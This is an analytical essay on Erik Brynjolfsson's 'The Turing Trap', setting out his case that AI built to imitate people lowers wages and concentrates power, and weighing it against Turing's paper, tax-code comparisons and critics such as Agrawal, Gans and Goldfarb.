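# Erik Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap": the argument and its reception

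## The essay and its case against the Turing test as an engineering goal

*The Turing Trap* (2022) is an essay by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson about which kind of artificial intelligence is worth building. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which he directs, posted it on 12 January 2022, and *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published it that spring.

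Brynjolfsson argues that AI can either copy what people already do or let them do things they could not do before. Copying makes workers replaceable, which lowers their pay and weakens their political voice, while extending human abilities creates more value in total and leaves workers a claim on it. He says researchers, companies and governments nevertheless all have reasons to favour copying. If they pursue it far enough, the economy may end up in a state where a few people hold the wealth and power and the rest have no way to improve their position. He calls that state the Turing Trap.

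Brynjolfsson had been working toward the idea for a decade. *Race Against the Machine* (2011), which he wrote with Andrew McAfee, distinguished technologies that people race against from those they race with. In an article based on the book, *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, they advised people to compete with machines and not against them. Brynjolfsson repeated the advice in a TED talk, *The key to growth* (2013), and he and McAfee extended it to machines that do mental work in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In *The Turing Trap* (2022), a Brookings webinar with the economist Anton Korinek, Brynjolfsson recalled that the theme became sharper once he read more of the research on complementing and substituting for workers. The essay connected this theme to the ideal in AI research that Alan Turing's test represents.

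### The terms

Turing, the British mathematician, set out the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to work out which is which. At first the players are a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often. In the best-known version, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its answers from a person's.

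*Human-like AI* is Brynjolfsson's term for AI that replicates human abilities. *Automation* means using a machine to do a task that a person now does, and *augmentation* means using a machine to let people do things they could not do before. Economists call a machine a *substitute* for labour if it lowers the demand for workers and a *complement* if it raises that demand. Brynjolfsson mostly treats automation as producing substitutes and augmentation as producing complements, although what a machine does is distinct from its later effect on the labour market. His example of jet engines shows why the first does not by itself determine the second. Jets let each pilot carry passengers many more miles in an hour, so fewer pilots could have flown the same traffic, but demand for air travel rose so much that the number of pilots grew.

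Brynjolfsson chose the terms "automation" and "augmentation" to replace "strong" and "weak" AI. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, had used "strong" for the pursuit of human-level machines, which he thought would be able to take over most of the tasks people do for pay, and "weak" for machines that help people. Given those names, Brynjolfsson is not surprised that strong AI attracted the best minds.

He also argues for the term "human-like" over "human-level", because "level" wrongly suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, perhaps with people at the top. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than anyone alive, and a chimpanzee beats people at short-term memory, but neither can do most of what people do. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is also a poor fit, because taken literally it would mean a system able to solve any problem that any person, animal or machine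 can solve, which would not be human-like.

Brynjolfsson later co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and calls this human-level AI, the label he had rejected. Because the paper has 33 authors, it is weak evidence that he changed his mind, and its method is partly consistent with his earlier point. *A Definition of AGI* scores ten abilities separately, each worth 10 percent, and finds a very uneven profile. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and nothing for storing new long-term memories. The ten scores are then added together, for a total of 27 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5. Since no ability can earn more than its 10 percent, a system that multiplies a million times faster than a person gets no extra credit for its speed.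 The total therefore measures how much of a person's range the machine covers, which is narrower than how capable it is.

### Why imitation appeals, and what it costs

Brynjolfsson objects to an excessive focus on making machines that copy people, but he grants that copying people has real uses. Narrow systems tend to fail when something unexpected happens, while human-like intelligence copes well, and building an artificial mind could teach us about our own. He also welcomes machines taking over dangerous, dull and dirty work.

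Part of the appeal to researchers is historical. Philosophers have long listed things no computer would ever do, such as play checkers, read print, translate, climb stairs or write poems, and engineers have treated each item as a challenge. The rest of the appeal is practical, because professors need projects for graduate students, and a problem that is new, useful and achievable can be as hard to devise as to solve. Copying a human ability avoids this difficulty, since people already doing the task proves that it is feasible and useful. Brynjolfsson calls this an existence proof, and there is none for a task that neither people nor machines have ever performed. At Brookings he added that AI researchers are astonishingly good at hitting whatever targets they are set, and that too many of those targets reward imitation. According to MIT News, the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues similarly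 argued in *Wired* that building business AI around the Turing test has produced a mismatch with what businesses need.

Imitating humans may also be the harder goal. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Brynjolfsson goes further, arguing that in many domains it is easier to build a machine that does something no human can do than one that matches ordinary people at everyday tasks. Humans evolved over millions of years to do things like comfort a baby, cross a cluttered forest or pick the ripest blueberry. Machines can see X-rays, etch millions of transistors onto silicon and scan billions of web pages, none of which humans evolved to do.

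Automating a whole job is harder still. An AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but by the essay's count the job includes twenty-six other tasks, such as reassuring a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. When Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations in 2018, they found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but could not do every task in any of them.

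One of the essay's own examples fits awkwardly with its claim about difficulty. Brynjolfsson quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, on a chess program that plays in an almost alien way, and the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who credits its strength to its not having learned from humans. But people already played chess, and the program beat them by a non-human method. The example therefore counts against copying how people work, but it offers little evidence about whether engineers should pick tasks that people already perform.

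Conversation is a harder case for Brynjolfsson. Bernardo Gonçalves, a Brazilian researcher who has written a book on Turing's argument, argues in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) that today's language models can pass for human with ordinary people, and that they learned to do so from data, not through scripted tricks. Holding a conversation is among the most ordinary tasks, and here imitation worked. The essay's extension of Moravec is more persuasive about physical tasks than about language, as its examples of the baby, the forest and the blueberry suggest.

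Brynjolfsson argues that imitating humans limits the gains from AI even when it succeeds. In Greek legend, the craftsman Daedalus built statues that moved and spoke. Brynjolfsson imagines that 3,500 years ago Daedalus had led a team of engineers and built machines to do every job then done in Greece, such as herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts, and burning incense and chanting over the sick. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it would have grown without limit as hours approached zero, even if output stayed the same. The Greeks would have had all the leisure they wanted, but they would still have died of diseases their medicine couldn't cure. Brynjolfsson says most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that no ancient king could have had, and little from making existing goods more cheaply.

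The story works because Brynjolfsson fixes the list of jobs. The machines can do everything the Greeks were doing, but apparently can't invent things, as the Greeks and their descendants went on to do. Humans progressed from incense to modern medicine, and a machine that truly replicated human abilities, including ingenuity, would presumably get there too. So the ceiling applies to automating a fixed set of tasks, but much less clearly to human-like AI as the essay defines it. Brynjolfsson moves from one to the other without acknowledging the shift. In his favour, companies often automate one existing task at a time, and the story describes them rather well.

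He supports the point by citing the economists David Autor, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who found that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that economies keep producing new kinds of work, but weaker evidence that augmentation produced it. Machines that took over old tasks also freed people to fill the new occupations, and the two effects cannot be separated using this figure alone.

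The essay's modern counterpart to the Daedalus example is Amazon. If Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers into existing bookshops, he would have cut costs slightly and changed little else. Amazon instead changed how people find, judge, buy and receive books, with a much larger selection, ratings and reviews, and ordering from home at any hour. The example is convincing about where the value lies, but the technology augments customers here. Brynjolfsson does not show that it gave Amazon's workers new abilities or more leverage than a bookshop cashier had, and his larger argument depends on workers keeping their leverage.

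### A bad target and a bad measure

These arguments concern the test as an engineering goal. At Brookings, ten months after the essay first appeared, Brynjolfsson also argued that the test is a bad measure of intelligence, though he had thought it a good one as a teenager. He compared it to a magician levitating a woman on stage, which shows that audiences are gullible, not that anyone has solved gravity.

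The two claims are independent and slightly in tension. A test could measure intelligence perfectly and still be a terrible target if the machines that pass it leave workers with no bargaining power. The essay's concern depends on machines that can do people's work, since a machine that only fools people in conversation is little threat to wages.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, rejects the charge that the test rewards trickery. He traces the charge to Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1960s program ELIZA used scripted psychological prompts to appear intelligent. Weizenbaum presented his experiment as a form of Turing's test. Turing, however, wanted a machine that learned, and in 1951 he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it ended up with a structure its makers had planned. He also knew that people could be fooled, and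 had written in 1948 that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. This shows that Turing was not naive, but it also weakens the test, because if a machine qualifies only when nobody engineered it to pass, judges need to know how it was built as well as how it converses.

### Did Turing set the target?

Gonçalves also answers the Turing Trap by name, pointing out that machines imitated human work long before Turing. Nineteenth-century knitting frames made fabric that an ordinary observer could not tell from a craftsman's, and made it faster and more cheaply. Saying that the frame augmented its operator ignores the other craftsmen who lost their living. He asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in a warehouse augment the workers or the other way around. He would sooner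 blame an economic model that concentrates the wealth from automation than Turing's 1950 test. He also wonders why people contest the automation of white-collar work when they often accepted it for blue-collar work.

The question about Amazon lands, for the reason already given. The defence of Turing himself is more complicated, because Turing's paper supports both sides.

Much of Turing's paper does not read like an engineering specification. He asks whether "imaginable computers" would do well at the game and sets aside whether existing ones would. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Gonçalves counts four different pairings of players, including a machine that imitates another machine, and notes that Turing never says how many interrogators a sound result would need. Turing had at first preferred chess as a testing ground, until two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and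 Michael Polanyi, insisted on something less bound by rules, which for Jefferson meant speech.

Turing also recognized that machines would be better than people at arithmetic. He wrote that a man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, so machines might well think in a way very different from ours. He called this objection to his test a very strong one, but set it aside because it need not trouble us if a machine does manage to play the game. In his sample dialogue, the machine waits thirty seconds before adding two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Gonçalves reads such lapses as a by-product of learning. Still, the example illustrates Brynjolfsson's complaint well, because under these rules a machine does better by hiding abilities that people lack.

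The last part of Turing's paper sets out a research programme, so the thought experiment also becomes a goal. Turing says the problem is "to find out how to programme these machines to play the game" and estimates that sixty programmers might manage it in fifty years. As a quicker way, he proposes building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He hopes that machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

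Later researchers took the test that way, and by Gonçalves's account it has served AI as a definition, a criterion and a goal. The 1955 proposal that set the field's programme defined the problem as getting a machine to do things that we would call intelligent if a person did them. That definition is looser than Turing's game, since a machine can meet it without passing for a person. But it still takes human behaviour as the standard, which is most of what Brynjolfsson says about Turing's influence. Turing was also aware of the consequences. Gonçalves recounts that when the physicist Douglas Hartree assured the public that computers would automate labour and not thought, Turing replied that "the masters" were liable to get replaced as well as the servants.

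The essay's argument doesn't depend on this history. If Turing had never written the paper, the existence proof would still tempt professors, and automating pottery would still produce only pots. The argument does depend on the ambition to match people steering a large share of AI work today, and the essay gives little evidence for that. It offers Nilsson's remarks, the philosophers' list and Brynjolfsson's acquaintance with the field, but no estimate of how much research aims at imitation, and it concedes that many of the most powerful systems are very unlike humans. Employers can also have reason to replace workers without any such test, as the owners of the knitting frames did, because a machine that does a worker's job saves a wage. Brynjolfsson would agree, since researchers are only one of the three groups he blames, and a better laboratory benchmark would not change the employer's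 payroll or the tax code.

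## Why human-like AI would lower wages and concentrate power

One employer's saving becomes a danger to workers in general, Brynjolfsson argues, once machines can replace most of them.

### From lower wages to lost power

Employers will pay no more for an hour of work than the value it adds. If a machine can do a task for ten dollars an hour, they have little reason to pay a person more. Brynjolfsson contrasts this with the bulldozer, which makes its driver worth far more to an employer than someone with a shovel. He says median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820 and takes this as a sign that augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of that time. The growth shows that technology as a whole raised the value of labour but, like the figure on new occupations, it doesn't distinguish the effects of augmentation from those of automation.

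Replacing people at one task doesn't have to lower wages overall. At Brookings, Brynjolfsson listed six factors that decide the outcome, which he had set out with Tom Mitchell: whether the machine substitutes for workers, whether it complements them, how much more people buy when prices fall, what they buy as they get richer, how the supply of workers responds to pay, and whether firms reorganise around the technology. His prediction of lower wages therefore depends on machines being good substitutes across a wide range of tasks, so that workers who lose one kind of work have little else to move into.

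He sees early signs in the United States, where the average real wage of people with only a high school education fell over forty years while the number of millionaires and billionaires grew. He names technology as the biggest single cause. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, 2020) put the fall at 6 percent for men with a high school diploma between 1980 and 2017. Over the same period, labour's share of income in private business outside farming dropped from 63 to 56 percent.

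Brynjolfsson expects the gains from automation to go to the people who own, invent and design the machines. How much they keep depends on competition. If many firms sell equally good AI, they will lower its price to compete, and customers will get much of the benefit. At Brookings, he noted that only a few companies could afford to train the largest models and that universities no longer could. His Stanford colleague Percy Liang hoped these models would become a utility, like electricity, that many smaller firms could build on.

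Lower pay is more dangerous when production can go on without workers, because they can no longer bargain by threatening to stop working. A fully automated economy could in principle pay everyone a good income, but people living on those payments would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines and would have no bargaining power if the payments shrank. Brynjolfsson expects concentrated wealth to bring concentrated political power, which would make the payments even less secure.

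This last step is the weakest. He supports it mainly with a remark, usually credited to the judge Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or great wealth in a few hands, but not both. However, people without economic leverage still have votes. Pensioners in rich democracies, for example, produce little for the market, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz give reasons on both sides in a chapter of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019). They argue that where workers are a majority of voters, innovators would be wise to support redistribution, because workers who lose from a technology have good reason to oppose that technology. But rich innovators may instead use their money to resist redistribution. Innovators had an interest in public schooling during the Industrial Revolution, and Korinek and Stiglitz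 warn that this interest may disappear once machines are smart enough.

Brynjolfsson's evidence that winners break their promises comes from free trade. Economists expected trade to make countries richer while hurting some workers and regions, so they proposed opening markets and compensating the losers out of the gains. The winners then used their growing power to avoid paying the compensation, and many workers ended up worse off. This history supports his doubts about promised redistribution, but it is a poorer model of the trap because the losers from trade were far from powerless. By his own account, their anger helped bring back tariffs.

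### Knowledge and ownership

Brynjolfsson also expects power to concentrate as the knowledge that businesses run on moves from people to companies. No one person can know more than a small part of what it takes to run even a medium-sized company, so this knowledge has always been spread across many people, which has also spread some economic and political power. Know-how in a person's head is also inalienable, because its owner can't pass all of it on and the law doesn't allow anyone else to own it. Once someone turns it into software or data, a company can own it, sell it and combine it with the know-how of thousands of others.

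Brynjolfsson explains why ownership matters so much using incomplete contracts theory, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in papers from 1986 and 1990. He had worked with Hart as a graduate student at MIT. The theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. When the contract leaves something open, whoever owns the asset decides what to do with it and can refuse to let others use it. Both sides know this in advance, so a person who owns something the other side needs can get a better deal even if no dispute ever arises.

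Suppose one technician is the only person who can keep a factory's old machines running. The company owns the machines and she has the know-how. Neither can produce anything without the other, so she can ask for good pay and a say in how the plant runs. If software trained on her repairs can guide any new recruit, the company owns everything it needs and she loses her bargaining power.

The theory fits the technician much better than it fits a supermarket cashier. The cashier's knowledge is also in her head, but thousands of other people have it, so her employer could replace her long before AI existed. Most workers have had leverage only as a group, through unions, strikes and labour shortages, and AI threatens that leverage only if it can replace the whole group. The recruit may also benefit at the technician's expense, since he can now do a job that used to take years to learn.

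### Why markets might automate too much

Brynjolfsson thinks an unregulated market will automate too much, which is a separate claim from saying that automation weakens workers. The usual case for trusting markets draws on the first welfare theorem, a result in economics. Under certain conditions, market prices lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem doesn't hold when innovation changes what an economy can produce or when there are externalities, meaning effects on people outside the market, and AI involves both. For example, a company that replaces its workers doesn't pay for what unemployment does to their families and towns, where Brynjolfsson mentions alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse.

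Markets could get the balance wrong in either direction. Inventors of labour-saving machines also create benefits they can't charge for, such as ideas that other firms copy, so markets might automate too little. Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Brynjolfsson cites on how markets can err, are more cautious than he is. They agree that the theorem doesn't cover innovation, and that an invention can pay its inventor while making society worse off, but they add that this probably doesn't apply to most innovation in AI.

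Korinek and Stiglitz are mainly concerned with how income gets distributed. In an ideal market, people would insure themselves against new technology before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, and the winners from AI would pay the losers. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology that hasn't been invented yet. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore regard redistribution as a substitute for it. In one of their models, machines replace workers perfectly, and in the long run all the gains go to things in fixed supply, such as land. Taxing these things doesn't discourage anyone from producing them, so a government could easily compensate the workers. If they are right, the obstacle to compensation is mostly political, which is also what Brynjolfsson fears.

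Managers have their own reasons to automate. Using a machine for a task that a person already does leaves the rest of the business unchanged, and a simple trial shows whether it works. Labour is the largest cost at almost every company, cutting costs is often easier than finding customers, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring. The best evidence of a bias towards automation is how easily it can be tested, because this could lead managers to automate even where augmentation would be more profitable. Cutting a company's largest cost is weaker evidence, since it may simply be a good decision.

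### The two-firm tax example

Brynjolfsson says lawmakers further encourage automation by taxing labour more heavily than capital. He imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The table below uses the top federal rates he gives for 2021, 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, and adds the 21 percent corporate rate and the 15.3 percent payroll tax. The figures are based on the assumptions that each employee earns $100,000 and that shareholders take all the profit left after corporate tax as long-term gains.

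| Tax, in millions of dollars | 1,000 workers | No workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate tax on $1 billion | 210 | 210 |
| Shareholders' tax on the remaining $790 million | 158 | 158 |
| Income tax on $100 million of wages | 37 | 0 |
| Payroll tax on the same wages | 15.3 | 0 |
| Total | 420.3 | 368 |

The venture without workers brings in about 12 percent less tax. This figure overstates the gap because the 37 percent rate applied only to income above roughly half a million dollars. Acemoglu and colleagues put the average income tax rate for the bottom 95 percent of earners at close to 10 percent. At that rate, the gap is $25.3 million, or about 6 percent.

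Brynjolfsson is right that the government collects less tax when AI replaces workers, and across a whole economy the loss could be large. Taxes on labour bring in two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to the RAND research brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). If AI displaced many workers, the government would lose revenue just when more people needed support.

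But the example doesn't show that the tax code rewards automation. Both companies keep the same $790 million after corporate tax, so owners gain nothing by doing without workers. The venture with workers brings in more tax because it generates more income, $1.1 billion in combined profits and wages. At the more realistic income tax rate, the government takes about 36 percent of that income, against about 37 percent from the venture without workers. Comparing the 37 percent top rate on wages with the 20 percent rate on capital gains also leaves out the corporate tax. A company pays 21 percent of its profit and shareholders pay 20 percent of the rest, for a total of 36.8 percent. Many shareholders pay less because they can put off selling, and heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherit.

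Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that labor is taxed more heavily than software and equipment. By their estimate, taxes take at least 25.5 percent of what an employer spends on a worker, so when an employer spends $100,000, the worker receives about $74,500 in value. They put the effective tax rate on software and equipment at about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

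The rate is so low largely because firms can write off equipment immediately. If a firm buys a $100 machine and the tax rate is 21 percent, deducting the full price at once saves it $21, so it pays only 79 percent of the cost. It also keeps 79 percent of what the machine later earns, so its rate of return is the same as if there were no corporate tax. A firm that borrows to buy the machine can deduct the interest too, and the tax may then become a subsidy.

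The tax code does favour machines, but comparing the two rates directly is misleading because the 5 percent applies only to the return on a machine after depreciation. On the figures that Acemoglu and colleagues use, software loses about 23 percent of its value each year and investors want a return of a little over 4 percent. A company with $100,000 of software therefore needs it to earn roughly $28,000 a year, and only the return, about $4,000, is taxed. Raising the rate from 5 to 25.5 percent would add about $1,300 a year, or less than 5 percent of the cost. That increase would lead few firms to hire a person instead of buying software, so most of the benefit of equal treatment would have to come from lower taxes on labour.

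The tax rates Brynjolfsson compared have changed little since 2021, but the treatment of equipment has changed more. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made the 37 percent top rate permanent and kept the 20 percent rate on long-term gains. The immediate write-off for equipment began to phase out after 2022, but the act restored it in full and made it permanent. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still gives 25.5 and 5 percent as today's rates, although the estimates come from the 2020 paper.

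Not everyone accepts these estimates or what follows from them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputed a similar comparison of taxes on labour and machinery in an MIT report, and argued that taxing machinery more heavily would slow wage growth (ITIF 2020). The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu and colleagues ignore the productive work cashiers can do once self-checkout machines free them. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly those cashiers find other work and how much it pays.

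### What Brynjolfsson would change

Brynjolfsson wants the tax code to treat the two kinds of business equally, and sees a case for going further and favouring wages, for instance through a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. He acknowledges that this contradicts a classic result in economics that capital should be taxed less than labour. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the result usually assumes the government can build up its own assets. If it must balance its budget instead, they calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4 percent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent. But the welfare gain would be worth only 0.38 percent of consumption, so tax reform looks useful but much too small to keep an economy out of the trap by itself.

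He also wants governments to provide training or pay companies to offer it. He cites an estimate that a company may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for each dollar it spends on machine learning. Companies have reason to train too few workers because those they train may leave for a competitor, and workers often can't afford training themselves.

Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives to an official list of approved technologies. Most technologies both replace and assist people, and the balance depends on how firms use them, so he doubts that any official could sort them in advance. Broad incentives would leave the decision to managers and engineers, much as a carbon tax encourages cleaner energy without the government choosing the power plants. At Brookings he suggested a value added tax as a more even-handed system. That suggestion needs more argument,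 because the usual kind of value added tax lets firms deduct the equipment they buy but not the wages they pay.

Avoiding a list would also rule out a tax that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend if labour taxes can't come down. They find that taxing machines at about 10 percent in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage would raise employment by 1.14 percent. To collect the tax, officials would have to decide which tasks those are, which is close to the judgement Brynjolfsson doesn't trust them to make.

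### How long workers stay indispensable

At Brookings in November 2022, Korinek suggested that the Turing Trap may be unavoidable in the long run because human abilities are finite. When a job consists of several steps that depend on one another, a machine that takes over some of them makes the remaining ones more valuable. Suppose a clerk processes an insurance claim in ten steps of equal length and software takes over nine. The clerk can now process ten times as many claims, and each hour of work is worth more as long as there are enough claims. When software takes over the tenth step, the clerk's hour is worth almost nothing. Technology would thus tend to augment workers early on and replace them later.

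Brynjolfsson largely agreed with the analysis. A tractor still needs a driver, he said, "at least for a while", and after that some other step might become valuable. He concluded that the line between automation and augmentation depends on how much of the system one looks at. He took this as another reason to prefer broad incentives to detailed rules. This is a fair defence of his policies, but it doesn't answer Korinek, because incentives can only delay the automation of the last step.

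Korinek also asked whether society should free people from labour instead of augmenting it. He said that paid work has been the main source of income for only about 250 years, and that economists' models treat it as a burden. Brynjolfsson replied that many people find meaning in work, and that places where jobs have vanished and people live on disability and welfare payments have some of the highest rates of suicide and deaths from drugs and alcohol. Those places are poor evidence about life on a secure and generous income, because people there lost income and status along with their jobs. His better reply was that people have no bargaining power if the economy doesn't need them, even if they enjoy their leisure.

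He then conceded that this protection would not last. He expected people to remain indispensable for "a few decades", after which society would need new institutions to give them political and bargaining power. He called designing these institutions very tricky and didn't describe them. One candidate, from Korinek and Stiglitz, is to give workers shares in companies. Shares would pay out whether or not the company needed their owners' labour, but a government that no longer answered to those owners could take the shares away.

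Brynjolfsson knew that some people expected faster progress. He had just had dinner with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who was talking about 2029 as the year when machines could do most of what people do. Four years later, such dates are more common. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation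 is 2040, which is eighteen years after the Brookings conversation and at the short end of "a few decades".

AI that outperforms experts does not necessarily make workers dispensable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) goes further, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In 2022, Brynjolfsson listed childcare, elder care, teaching, deliveries and innovation among the work that only people could do. Innovation's place on that list already looks doubtful, now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold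 laundry at roughly human speed by next year, but that is still a long way from looking after a child.

Even so, the dates matter for Brynjolfsson's proposals, because tax incentives change technology slowly and workers are most likely to win new institutions while employers still need them. Workers have about fourteen years left to win them on Erdil's median forecast, and may have only four on Patel's.

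## Critics who say the split between automation and augmentation misleads

Brynjolfsson's argument depends on automation and augmentation affecting workers differently. In the most direct reply to the essay, *The Turing Transformation*, University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) doubt that the two reliably do. They argue that when a machine takes over a scarce skill, many people who lack that skill may get better work, an outcome they call a Turing Transformation. In their view, inequality depends mostly on whose tasks a machine takes over, so researchers and governments should focus on how AI affects workers, not on whether it copies them.

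### How automating a skill can raise pay

Their model adapts one of Acemoglu's. A job combines two tasks, such as navigating and driving, and neither is useful without the other. Anyone can do the common task, but only some workers have the skill for the other.

Suppose only one of three workers has the skill. Each has two hours to work and could earn 0.2 an hour elsewhere, with the value of one unit of the product set at 1. The skilled worker spends an hour on each task and makes one unit. Her pay is between 0.4, what she could earn elsewhere, and 1, the value of what she produces. The other two work elsewhere for 0.4 each. A firm could hire one of them for the common task and keep her on the skilled one, but splitting the job would lose 40 percent of the output, so the firm does better to give her both tasks.

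Now suppose AI can do the skilled task at a cost of 0.3 per unit. All three workers can spend both hours on the common task. After the same 40 percent loss, each makes 1.2 units, and paying for the AI leaves 0.84. For the three together:

3 workers × 2 hours × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.52

If firms compete for workers, all of this goes to wages, and total wages in the sector rise from at most 1 to 2.52. The two newcomers earn 0.84 each, more than double what they earned elsewhere. The skilled worker may earn less than before, since she could have been earning as much as 1.

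The jump from 1 to 2.52 overstates the benefit, because the newcomers were already earning 0.8 between them. Counting that, the three workers' total pay rises from at most 1.8 to 2.52, which is still a gain of 40 percent. The skilled worker's loss is also not certain. She makes 1 by herself and only 0.84 with AI, so a firm might leave her job unchanged and give the AI to the newcomers. Her pay would then depend on how well she could bargain.

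The result changes if she is the only worker available. AI then opens the job to nobody new, and if the firm adopted it, her pay could fall from 1 to 0.84. The firm has no reason to adopt AI that lowers production, but it could use the threat of adopting it to push her pay down. Agrawal and colleagues accept that this case might be called a Turing Trap. They therefore show that Brynjolfsson's outcome depends on how many people are waiting to enter the job, not that it is impossible.

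The good outcome also depends on workers getting the gains. If a single company owned the AI and raised its price from 0.3 to about 0.67, each newcomer would earn 0.4, no more than before. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI's owners will have enough market power to do this. Brynjolfsson worries that they will, but the model assumes they will not. The model also holds the price of the product fixed, although output more than triples. If that price and the cost of AI both halved, the newcomers would earn 0.42, which would give them little reason to change jobs.

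### Whose skill the machine replaces

Their best-known example is the London taxi. Since 1865, drivers have had to pass a test of their knowledge of the city's streets, and most study for three or four years. Navigation apps now give anyone the same directions for free. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, as Brynjolfsson would predict, but the apps also let almost anyone with a car do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. Many of them worked part time, so the comparison exaggerates the growth in work, but it still shows how many people the old skill requirement kept out.

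Agrawal and colleagues expect something similar in medicine. The United States had 760,000 doctors in 2021, with a median income above $200,000, and 3 million registered nurses. AI that diagnoses illness could let nurses do more of doctors' work and reduce doctors' pay. Some of the evidence comes from a 2019 study that Brynjolfsson himself co-authored, which found that machine translation raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent. The software copied a skill that translators sell, and it helped merchants who lacked that skill.

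Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can widen inequality. Personal computers came out of a research tradition aimed at extending human abilities, yet they mostly helped educated workers and reduced the number of middle-wage jobs. The internet also favoured people who were already well paid. It is the better example, because computers hurt bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers by automating their routine tasks, and Brynjolfsson could cite this harm as support for his argument. Agrawal and colleagues don't insist on classing computers as augmentation, and say that one person's augmentation can be another's automation.

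Brynjolfsson concedes in a note to the essay that the distinction between complements and substitutes "can be trickier in practice" than in theory, and he later made a similar concession at Brookings. Both concessions are about how hard it is to classify a technology. The Toronto economists' objection is more serious, because even a perfect classification wouldn't show which workers gain.

### Which abilities should improve

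Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School in Barcelona, built a model that is more favorable to Brynjolfsson's argument. *The Turing Valley* (2024) studies how workers' total income changes as AI gets better at different things. In their model, solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge, as treating a patient takes both a correct diagnosis and a clear conversation. When AI can't solve a problem alone, it can ask a person, and each can supply knowledge the other lacks.

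Suppose a doctor can make the right diagnosis in 50 percent of cases and handle the conversation in 60 percent. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, she can treat 30 percent of patients alone. She can also help AI with two cases in the time it takes to treat one herself. Machines are plentiful, so renting one costs only what it would produce alone, and the doctor gets all the extra value of working together. The table shows her pay with three versions of the AI, where 1 is the value of one successful treatment. The doctor's abilities come from Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, while the AI's are chosen for this example.

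| AI's diagnosis | AI's conversation | AI alone succeeds | AI and doctor succeed | Doctor's pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 54% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 40% | 36% | 54% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.00 |

With the first version, the AI alone fails in 82 of 100 cases, and the doctor rescues 36 of those. Her help therefore works 44 percent of the time, and because she can give it twice, she rescues 0.88 cases on average. Improving the AI's conversation, where it is worse than she is, only lets it solve alone cases that the pair could already solve, so a higher share of the cases left to her are hopeless. Improving its diagnosis, where it is already better than she is, lets the pair treat patients whom neither could treat before.

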